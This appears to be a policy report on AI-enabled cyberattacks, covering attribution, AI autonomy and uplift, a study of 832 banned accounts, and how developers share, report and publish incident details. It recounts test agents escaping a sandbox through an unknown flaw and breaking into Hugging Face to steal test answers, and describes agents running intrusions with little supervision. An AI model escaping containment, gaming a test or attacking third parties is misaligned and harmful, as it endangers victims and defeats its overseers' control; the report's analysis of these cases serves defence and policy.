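| OpenAI, Korean-language accounts | overlap with Trellix, language, working hours | no independent attribution |
| Anthropic, GTG-20006 | a Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets | "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard |
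| Anthropic, GTG-10007 | operators' studies and job interviews | Chinese speakers "likely residing in Changsha" |
| Google, attack on an unknown flaw | style of the code | high confidence that criminals used AI |
| Volexity, UTA0388 | invented senders, incoherent emails | medium confidence in automation |
| Proofpoint, UNK_FistBump | shared backdoor, but different loader and server set-up | distinct from TA415 "at this time" |

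None of these phrases comes with a probability, and they apply to different questions. Google's high confidence applies to whether the criminals used AI, not to who they were. "Consistent with" leaves room for other explanations. For example, Chinese-language prompts about Taiwanese chip companies fit a Chinese intelligence service, but also a contractor who hopes to sell to one.

Wording can also change within one company. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the work of GTG-1002 to "a Chinese state-sponsored group". Ten months later, Anthropic's September report called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The change may reflect loose drafting or reduced confidence in the attribution, and the difference would matter to a government deciding whether to protest to Beijing.

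Google's new names for groups are easy to remember, but they don't show how confident an attribution is. The second word gives a group's origin or type, so RELIC means Russia and CASTLE means China. An analyst who is fairly sure that a group is Russian and one who is certain would both use RELIC. Google does keep the label UNC, for "uncategorized", for clusters in the early stages of an investigation.

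### What the model did, and whether the attack worked

To describe the AI's role, analysts need to separate what the model did from what people decided. The Paris Peace Forum uses three degrees of autonomy, citing IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy:

- **Assistive:** a person directs every step, and the model helps with tasks such as writing scripts or phishing emails.
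- **Agentic:** a person sets the aim and checks in, while the system chains tasks together and operates tools with partial autonomy.
- **Fully autonomous:** the system carries out the operation from end to end without meaningful human involvement.

In September 2026, Anthropic described systems of several AI agents that attacked many victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made the money. Whether these operations were agentic or fully autonomous depends on whether choosing a target counts as meaningful human involvement. This ambiguity may explain why Google's analysts could describe exploit_agent, two months later, as the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent for AI's share of the GTG-1002 campaign doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because the remainder could have been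 routine checking or all the important decisions.

More AI autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its September report. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper and faster, so attackers can target victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

Checking whether an attack worked is a separate task, and "targeted" and "breached" are easy to confuse. The hacktivist who relied on stolen keys had a list of 42 targets and, Anthropic found, breached at least 14 of them. In November 2025, IAPS wrote that the impact of the GTG-1002 operation was unknown. Anthropic later stated that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

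### Uplift needs a comparison

Uplift is the difference between the harm that occurred with AI and the harm that would have occurred without it. An investigator can observe at most the former.

Suppose a gang uses a model to break into 30 companies in a month. The uplift is five companies if the gang would have broken into 25 without the model, and 27 if it would have broken into only three. The prompts could be identical in both cases. They show what the gang asked for, but not what it would have done if the model had refused, such as using another model, downloading a free tool or hiring somebody. Often the prompts don't reliably show that the 30 break-ins happened either.

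Combining several companies' records would help with the second problem more than the first. The Paris Peace Forum concedes that even combined records may not show whether AI improved a phishing campaign or sped up the development of an attack. It sees more value in following trends across many cases.

Investigators can use indirect evidence in place of the missing number. They could compare a group's speed before and after it adopted AI, though the group may have hired people or changed targets in the meantime. They could also use a ban as a rough test. If a group's phishing emails become scarcer or clumsier after it loses its accounts, the model was probably contributing something. If nothing changes, either the model wasn't much help or the group found another, as the operators who were already looking into DeepSeek might have done. This test requires a developer that knows the date of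 the ban and a security company that sees the emails.

Companies assess AI's contribution differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gave attackers new capabilities. In the UNK_DropPitch case it found none, only "incremental efficiency" such as fewer language errors and faster debugging. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth, and found large gains in its September cases, though it also says that none of those operations depended on an entirely novel technique. OpenAI could therefore report that an operation involved nothing new, while Anthropic reported that the same operation let one person do the work of a team. Speed and scale may matter more to victims than novelty, because a familiar attack does more damage when it happens far more often.

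### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Case reports describe a few unusual attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (June 2026), covers a broader group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so the group is neither a complete set nor a random sample of banned accounts.

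For each account, they summarized the activity and matched the techniques described in the summary to ATT&CK identifiers. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics, the broad aims that techniques serve. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches.

| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
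|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

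The table shows how many accounts used each technique, not how often they used it. There were about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, which suggests that each technique was counted roughly once per account. If so, an attacker who moved through one victim's network would be counted the same as one who moved through fifty.

The number of techniques an actor uses is a limited guide to how dangerous it is. Guru and colleagues consider GTG-1002 the most dangerous actor in the study, but several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. GTG-1002 stood out because it had connected Claude Code to hacking tools, so the AI could scan systems, steal credentials and move through a network without waiting for instructions at each step. A person directed the final download of the stolen data.

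ATT&CK has identifiers for the individual actions in that campaign, but none for what connected them. The researchers list several missing behaviours:

- an AI agent coordinating the stages of an attack
- an AI changing course in real time after what it finds
- an AI executing an attack without human intervention
- an AI choosing its own targets

All 13,873 observations fitted the ATT&CK catalogue, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is nearly complete. The researchers were extracting techniques in order to match them to ATT&CK, so behaviour without an identifier had no obvious place in the count. They want new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. In its October 2025 case, OpenAI instead used labels such as "LLM-Assisted Reconnaissance and Discovery". These labels record that a model helped with a step, but not whether it decided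 on the next one.

### How the risk score works

The researchers also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three components:

- **Threat, 0 to 35 points:** how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, how they evade detection and what threat intelligence says about them.
- **Vulnerability, 0 to 35 points:** how far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and programmatic access get the most points because they can automate actions.
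- **Impact, 0 to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences, as judged by automatic classifiers and investigators.

In an invented example, an account owner uses Claude Code to write a password stealer and says he plans to sell the passwords. He gets 24 points for threat and 29 for vulnerability. Investigators find no victims or other consequences, so he gets 0 for impact and a total of 53. They later discover that he has used the program on several people and raise his impact score to 15, which brings his total to 68.

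Traditional risk formulas multiply the three factors. With each factor converted to a fraction of its maximum, the first version of this account would score 24/35 × 29/35 × 0/30, which is zero. Guru and colleagues add the factors instead so that they can notice such a person before there is a victim. For the same reason, they want the score to register a beginner who happens to make a dangerous program without meaning any harm.

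But the same total can describe very different people. That beginner might get 6 for threat, 32 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, which also comes to 53. Someone deciding whether to call the police or send a warning would need to see the three components. The researchers say the total measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score doesn't measure uplift either, although they sometimes discuss it as if it did. No part of it compares the attack with the same attack without AI. An expert who could have written the password stealer unaided gets extra points for skill, even though the model may have helped him less than it would have helped a beginner. The skill points have little effect on the ranking. Removing them left the top six accounts in the same order, and the rankings of all 832 accounts with and without them had a correlation of 0.96.

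### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check the gaps in ATT&CK by searching the public catalogue for an entry on AI agents that coordinate an attack. Other companies could test the broad pattern on their own records. If OpenAI's banned accounts also used models mostly for preparation, the finding would probably reflect how attackers use AI in general, not just how Anthropic catches them.

The scores are much harder to reproduce because they depend on private conversations, Anthropic's classifiers, its investigators' judgement and Claude's grading of the attackers' technical skill. Outsiders also cannot test whether the results hold for a different sample of banned accounts.

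In the study, the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (moving from machine to machine) had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. This finding deserves some caution, because someone who is already moving through a victim's network is likely to get more impact points, so part of the relationship may be built into the score. By contrast, the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score, at 0.27.

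The most striking result is the trend. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Some invented numbers show that it could account for the whole rise:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts on the platform | 400 | 400 |
| Riskier accounts found | 120 (30%) | 300 (75%) |
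| Low-risk accounts on the platform | 600 | 600 |
| Low-risk accounts found | 240 (40%) | 240 (40%) |
| Riskier share of accounts found | 33% | 56% |

In this example, the attackers haven't changed, but Anthropic has become two and a half times as good at finding the riskier ones. That would be a big improvement for six months, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but a smaller improvement could explain part of it. A more capable model could also explain part of it, because the score includes how far the model could enable harm. If many accounts were just below the medium threshold, a few extra points each would have moved a lot of them over it.

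The researchers' best evidence for a real change is a shift towards work inside victims' networks. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts to exploit, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. But a detector that had become better at spotting such work would produce the same shift. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by counting only the accounts that its March 2025 detectors would have caught and scoring both halves of the year by the same rules. This check matters more for the next study, because Anthropic has since tuned its detection to the behaviour it found in the highest-risk accounts.

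## Telling victims, other companies and authorities before publication

A warning can be useful long before an investigation is complete. A business that is losing data can change a stolen password without knowing whether the thief works for a gang or a government. A developer can therefore start warning people once it has good evidence of a break-in, even if it publishes its report months later.

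Take an invented case. On a Monday morning, an analyst at an AI developer finds an account whose owner spent the weekend using the developer's coding agent to break into a water company in California. The conversations contain:

- a working administrator password for the water company's network
- a list of 12 other utilities that the attacker wants to try next
- the address of a control server rented from a cloud provider
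- a remark that a rival developer's model wrote the malware

Several people could do something with this information.

| Recipient | Channel | What the developer could pass on | A useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water company | phone call, perhaps through a cyber agency | the stolen account, login times, server address | the same day |
| The 12 other utilities | email, or their industry's sharing centre | the attacker's method, server address | one or two days |
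| The cloud provider | its abuse desk | server address and exact times of use | hours |
| The rival developer | an industry agreement, or a known contact | account details, malware, prompts that got past safeguards | a few days |
| Police | a liaison officer or online portal | payment records and other clues to identity | hours if lives are at risk |
| A cyber agency | its reporting portal or a partnership | indicators and techniques | one or two days |

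The speeds are only suggestions. An American developer wouldn't have to send any of these messages in a case of this size, because the AI laws described below probably wouldn't apply.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. In its scheme, information sharing is continuous and two-way, while an incident report goes only to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering.

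In the invented case, a message to the rival developer is information sharing. A notice to a state office under an AI law would be incident reporting. Removing the attacker from the network is incident response, and the water company would do most of it. The phone call to the water company doesn't fit neatly into any of these three categories. It is voluntary, like information sharing, but a single event prompts it and the developer may get nothing in return.

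The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep these activities apart partly because companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that very broad duties would make serious cases harder to pick out, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they assume the cause is already known. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow duties. But the point about sharing is plausible, since lawyers will probably advise against sharing information informally if they expect it to lead to a regulatory filing.

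### Warning the victim

The developer should probably phone the water company rather than email it, because an attacker with an administrator's password may be reading its email. A stranger who claims to work for an AI company and wants to discuss passwords sounds a lot like a fraudster, so it may be quicker to go through a cyber agency or a security company that the water company already knows. The water company needs to know which account the attacker is using, when they logged in and where their server is, but it doesn't need the attacker's full conversations with the AI.

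The developer must also decide whether to ban the attacker before or after the call. A ban stops the attacker from using this model but reveals that somebody has noticed, and the attacker might react by encrypting the network at once. If the developer waits, the attacker can keep using its product to commit a crime. One compromise would be to call first and ban the account within a few hours, whether or not anyone at the water company has answered.

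The 12 other utilities need a more careful message, because the attacker may not have reached them yet. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report had 42 targets and breached at least 14. If Anthropic had told all 42 that someone had broken in, it could have been wrong about up to 28 of them, and some might have paid for an unnecessary investigation.

If the attacker was using a stolen key, the key's owner may be another victim. The company that sold the access, either the developer or a cloud provider, has the owner's contact details.

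Outsiders rarely learn how quickly victims are told. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had caused it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, listed how quickly OpenAI had alerted the affected parties as one of the questions still open that month. The timing is likely to be even less clear in less prominent cases, such as an attack on a small water company.

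### Telling the cloud provider and rival developers

The cloud provider can switch off the control server, but it may be better to copy the disk first, because the files could show which other networks the attacker has entered. The provider needs exact times as well as an address to find the right customer, because cloud addresses are reassigned between customers. The developer can supply both without sharing any prompts. The developer may never learn what the provider found, because the provider also has to protect its customers' confidentiality.

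The main formal channel for telling rivals is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are piloting it. The agreement is voluntary and comes with legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to. Members can share three categories of information.

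| Category | What it covers | Does the invented case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and flaws | ways to defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks | yes, if the attacker tricked the model |
| Threats | unauthorised access to a model, or manipulation of it | yes, if the attacker used a stolen key |
| Capabilities of concern | abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking | perhaps, if the model showed a dangerous new ability |

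A paying customer who attacks a water company with an ordinary model, without tricking the model, fits none of the categories well. The categories mostly concern attacks on models and what models can do, whereas the rival developer would want to know who the attacker is. Members may read the categories more broadly, however. One of the agreement's nine permitted uses of shared information is compiling indicators of compromise and profiles of threat actors, which suggests that members expect to exchange details about attackers.

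All nine uses have to serve safety or security. A rival that received the attacker's email address could search its own accounts for it. It could also use the attacker's prompts to test its safeguards, or generate training data from them to fix a known weakness, but it couldn't use them just to improve its model's coding ability.

It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it doesn't describe any exchanges or say how many took place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in late 2025 that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The May 2026 brief explains what members may do with information but not how often they do it.

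The agreement also can't help much if the other model comes from a company outside the group, such as xAI or DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which makes the Grok models, systematically shares incident data with industry partners. The phishing operators whom OpenAI caught in 2025 were looking into DeepSeek. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to add other AI companies and is exploring how to share information with governments.

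### Telling police and cyber agencies

Police want evidence about a person, such as payment records and phone numbers. A cyber agency wants technical details it can send to other possible victims. (What governments can conclude from this material is a separate matter, discussed later.)

In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US cyber agency, published a playbook for sharing information about AI through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can share information voluntarily, what protections apply and what CISA does with the information it receives (CISA, 2025). It covers incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems". A break-in at the developer itself would clearly qualify, but the water company's case is less clear because the AI system was the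 attacker's tool, not the target.

The US government has also proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) specifically for AI. Companies in many industries use ISACs to warn each other about attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the job of establishing the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nick Andersen, the CISA official, didn't know when it would be finished.

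More recently, a White House AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Members also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but did not adopt any rules. CISA isn't on the task force, and experts said in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

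### The law that protects sharing

Much of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA. The Act authorises companies to exchange threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government, and it protects them from liability for specified monitoring and sharing. Sharing is voluntary, so the Act doesn't define which events companies must report or set a deadline. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

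In the invented case, the control server's address is clearly an indicator. The law less clearly covers the attacker's full conversation history, since much of it may be unrelated to the attack. A cautious lawyer might approve sharing the address days before finishing a review of the conversations.

Congress has kept the law going with short extensions. One ran to 30 January 2026, and the House then backed another to 30 September, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that wants a long-term renewal. A law approved in September set the December date. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech,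 according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the law expires, the developer can still phone the water company, but without this protection. Lawyers would probably want to check more of the messages first, which could delay a same-day warning until the following week.

Infrastructure companies have already lost a related protection. The Department of Homeland Security set up a council called ANCHOR-CI, where these companies and the government can discuss threats. Its predecessor protected participants from liability, but ANCHOR-CI's charter doesn't, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

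### What companies have promised

Since most of this is voluntary, a company's promises are one of the few guides to what it will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks (published policies on managing catastrophic risks) against 65 criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scored higher than "we may".

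One criterion covers sharing information with peers and governments. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less.

Anthropic earned its 90% by promising to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than a certain safety level, and to share worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Neither promise would lead anyone to warn the water company, so these scores are easy to misread. G42's promise to share threat intelligence with industry partners and Amazon's promise to share threat patterns and indicators through the Frontier Model Forum are closer to what the case requires.

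OpenAI's many reports on misuse didn't count towards its 10%, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's framework mentions working with governments and industry but doesn't specify what it would share. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. One researcher did the first round of scoring for the governance criteria, including this one, and two others reviewed all the scores.

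The study also shows that companies can change their commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations. By August, its framework said only that "we may notify" them. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic replaced the policy on which its 90% score was based, so the score doesn't describe its current commitments.

A company may have reason to prefer vague wording, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that says it may call the police is much less likely to break its word than one that promises to call them immediately.

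Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had acted on their voluntary pledges. The companies made these pledges to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, and one was to share information about risks. The researchers turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team then settled the rest together.

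Four of the questions were about information sharing:

- All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing.
- Nine (56.3%) shared information with other companies.
- Seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that shared information on risks.
- Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government.

OpenAI and Anthropic got credit on the last question for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. This access is useful, but it is different from telling an agency about an attacker. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to publicise confidential warnings, and the pledge on sharing didn't require them to publish proof that they had kept it. The evidence predates the Frontier Model Forum agreement, so some of the answers might be different now.

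In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for formal procedures for reporting serious incidents and found no information about any at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government about models needing stronger protections, and that Google DeepMind "aim[s] to" share information about models that pose a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI told the institute that it has incident response plans and can quickly withdraw a model worldwide. Withdrawal could help OpenAI contain a faulty model, but it isn't a way to notify the water company.

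| Company | Score for promises to share, in Stelling and colleagues | Evidence of sharing with government, in Wang and colleagues | Promise to alert government about a dangerous model, in the Future of Life Institute's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | yes | yes |
| Amazon | 75% | none found | not covered |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 50% | none found | "aim[s] to" share |
| OpenAI | 10% | yes | none found |

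The studies measured different things, so OpenAI looks secretive in one column and unusually open in the next. None measured how often companies warned victims or how long they took to do so.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to report fall on different people depending on the law.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | developers of frontier models | a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice |
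| New York's RAISE Act | developers of frontier models | the same definition | 72 hours | an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | the European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | operators of critical infrastructure | a qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA |

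Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

If the attacker in the invented case steals the water company's customer records, the developer does not have to report it, because nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the attacker instead shuts down the pumps and three people are injured, the developer probably still does not have to report it. The two categories that require only death or bodily injury cover stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model that is out of control, and ordinary misuse by a customer fits neither.

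Under SB 53, a cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so even an attack that caused $2 billion in damage might not qualify. If the attacker approved each step, the developer could argue that the definition doesn't apply. Deciding how much of an attack a person directed, which is already hard for analysts, would then also be a legal question.

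The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, even if it causes no physical or financial harm. In the invented case, the attacker may have deceived the developer, but the model didn't. A customer's use of a model to hack someone would therefore rarely trigger a report under these state laws.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted

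The Hugging Face case seems a better candidate for a mandatory report because the attacker was OpenAI's own system. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes.

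Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the state laws. With no deaths, injuries or huge losses, only the category on deception was left, and that requires all of the following:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, which may qualify. But they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide it.
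- It did so outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skills and, as far as the two lawyers knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- The incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

They object more broadly that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the definition applies, although reporting is meant to obtain that information. They would require reports of especially serious events, such as a stolen model or a loss of control, even when no harm has occurred. They also want reports on events that reveal something unexpected about a model's abilities or failures in a company's security.

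Even if the laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would slow down the emergency work, the law could require a brief notice at first and the details later. This would also partly address the Frontier Model Forum's concern that early deadlines lead to unreliable reports.

One argument for keeping the definition narrow is that if every break-in involving a model required a report, developers would have to file on hundreds of minor cases, and a small state office might miss the serious ones. Anthropic alone banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year. But Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state reports require so little that the law could cover more events without adding much work.

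### Europe, China and critical infrastructure

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" makes it easier to include an attack carried out by a developer's customer. If the water company were in Lyon and the attack destroyed its pumping controls, the model's developer might well have to report it. The theft of a customer list would be harder to classify.

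The developer may never learn what happened to the pumps, in which case it can't report it. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, partly addresses this. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must look for incidents in sources such as media reports and give users and outsiders a way to report them. After the first report, they send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the harm, the affected parties, the model's involvement and the root cause, which is far more than the state laws require.

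China's rules cover misuse by customers more directly. Measures from 2023 require generative AI providers to report user misuse and unlawful content to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these rules aim to control information rather than prevent catastrophes, but they still create a routine channel from AI companies to the government. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it has contacts at the relevant agencies and a protocol for reaching them at any hour.

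In the United States, the water company may eventually have to report the invented attack. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require the operators it covers to report incidents to CISA. In April 2024, CISA proposed the rule that will put the act into effect. It missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

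CIRCIA is unlikely to require the AI developer to report the attack, because it took place on the water company's network. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that calls on the US to designate AI as critical infrastructure. That could bring AI developers under similar rules, but probably for attacks on their own systems rather than attacks by their customers.

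A report from the water company would not necessarily mention AI either. In November, CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that describes the attacker's activity in MITRE ATT&CK terms, but Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK has no identifier for an AI agent that coordinates an attack. The water company also might not know that such an agent was involved unless the developer had told it.

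A call from the developer could also start the water company's legal deadline for reporting the incident. Once CIRCIA's rule is in force, an operator will have 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has occurred. A convincing call on Monday afternoon might be enough to establish that belief, and the water company would then have to file its report by Thursday afternoon while still trying to get the attacker out.

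## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

An AI developer writing a public report on an attack can decide separately for each detail whether to publish it now, publish it later, or give it only to people who need it. After the attack on the invented water company, the developer has server addresses, conversations, a copy of the malware and the company's name. The report would be useless if it left out all of these details, but publishing all of them would embarrass the company and might help the next attacker.

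### Seven kinds of detail

Publishing indicators of compromise helps any defender who can search for them, especially one outside the private sharing groups, but it also alerts the attacker, who can move to a new server. It can harm victims too, because an attacker who works from inside a victim's cloud leaves traces that point to the victim. Delaying publication briefly often solves these problems, though indicators become worthless if the delay is long. In the case of ScopeCreep, a malware operation, OpenAI credits quick reporting to industry partners with getting a malicious code repository taken down. If OpenAI had published the repository's address first, the operator could have moved the files.

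Techniques are usually safe to publish. For example, the ScopeCreep operator used ChatGPT to help write commands that make Windows' built-in antivirus program ignore certain files. Defenders who read this can check for unexpected antivirus exceptions without seeing the commands, and most malware authors already know the technique. But if a new technique relies on a flaw that nobody has fixed, the developer should wait for the fix before publishing it.

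Publishing an attacker's prompts helps other developers test their safeguards and helps outsiders judge how much of the work the AI did. But other attackers can copy a prompt that defeats a safeguard, and a conversation about a break-in may contain the victim's passwords. Delaying publication doesn't help much, since the prompt may still work on an open-weight model years later. The developer can give the full text to other developers and describe it to everyone else.

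Malware samples are most useful to companies that make security products. Anyone else who downloads one could run or adapt it, and it may stay dangerous for years, so it makes sense to give samples only to vetted researchers. A public report can include the file's fingerprint, which lets defenders search for the malware but doesn't let anyone rebuild it.

Naming victims can help their customers, who may need to change passwords, but it can also attract other attackers and add to the pressure on a victim facing extortion. The victim should normally tell its customers itself, and the developer can name the victim afterwards if the victim agrees. Until then, the developer can publish the victim's industry and country, which give other companies some idea of whether they are at risk.

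Publishing a detection method helps other developers find the same kind of abuse, but attackers who know the method can avoid triggering it. Developers can instead share their methods with one another and publish only how well they worked. For example, an Anthropic executive told Congress that the company uses classifiers and YARA rules, which search for known patterns, and that it caught one campaign within two weeks. This lets outsiders judge how quickly the company detected the campaign without revealing the patterns.

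Publishing evidence for attribution helps governments and other analysts check who was responsible, but it also shows attackers which mistakes gave them away. Developers can safely publish evidence that is already public, such as the Trellix report that OpenAI (2025) compared with its Korean-language accounts. OpenAI also disclosed that the activity fitted two time zones, UTC+8 and UTC+9, and a careful group could change its working hours in response. A developer can give more sensitive evidence to governments and trusted analysts, and publish its conclusion with a level of confidence.

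### Why companies withhold details

Companies rarely explain why they left something out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page states only that the company shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". Most of the reasons in this table are therefore inferences from how companies behave.

| Reason for withholding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching attackers | the security company Trend Micro gives this reason for leaving out low-level code | documented |
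| Legal liability | industry groups want to keep the legal protection for sharing threat data | documented for private sharing, inferred for publication |
| Victims' confidentiality | Anthropic's September 2026 report leaves most victims unnamed | inferred |
| Open investigations | Anthropic works with authorities on some cases before it publishes | inferred |
| Users' privacy | conversations can contain personal data, including other people's | inferred |
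| Exposing safeguards | members of Congress worried that attackers study how companies catch them | inferred |
| Commercial interest | critics suspect that companies avoid details that others could use to contradict them | inferred |

Any of the inferred reasons could be true, but unless a company explains why it withheld a detail, readers can't tell whether it is protecting a victim or itself. One sentence would often be enough, such as "We are holding back the server addresses until police have copied the disks."

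### Can attackers turn a report into malware?

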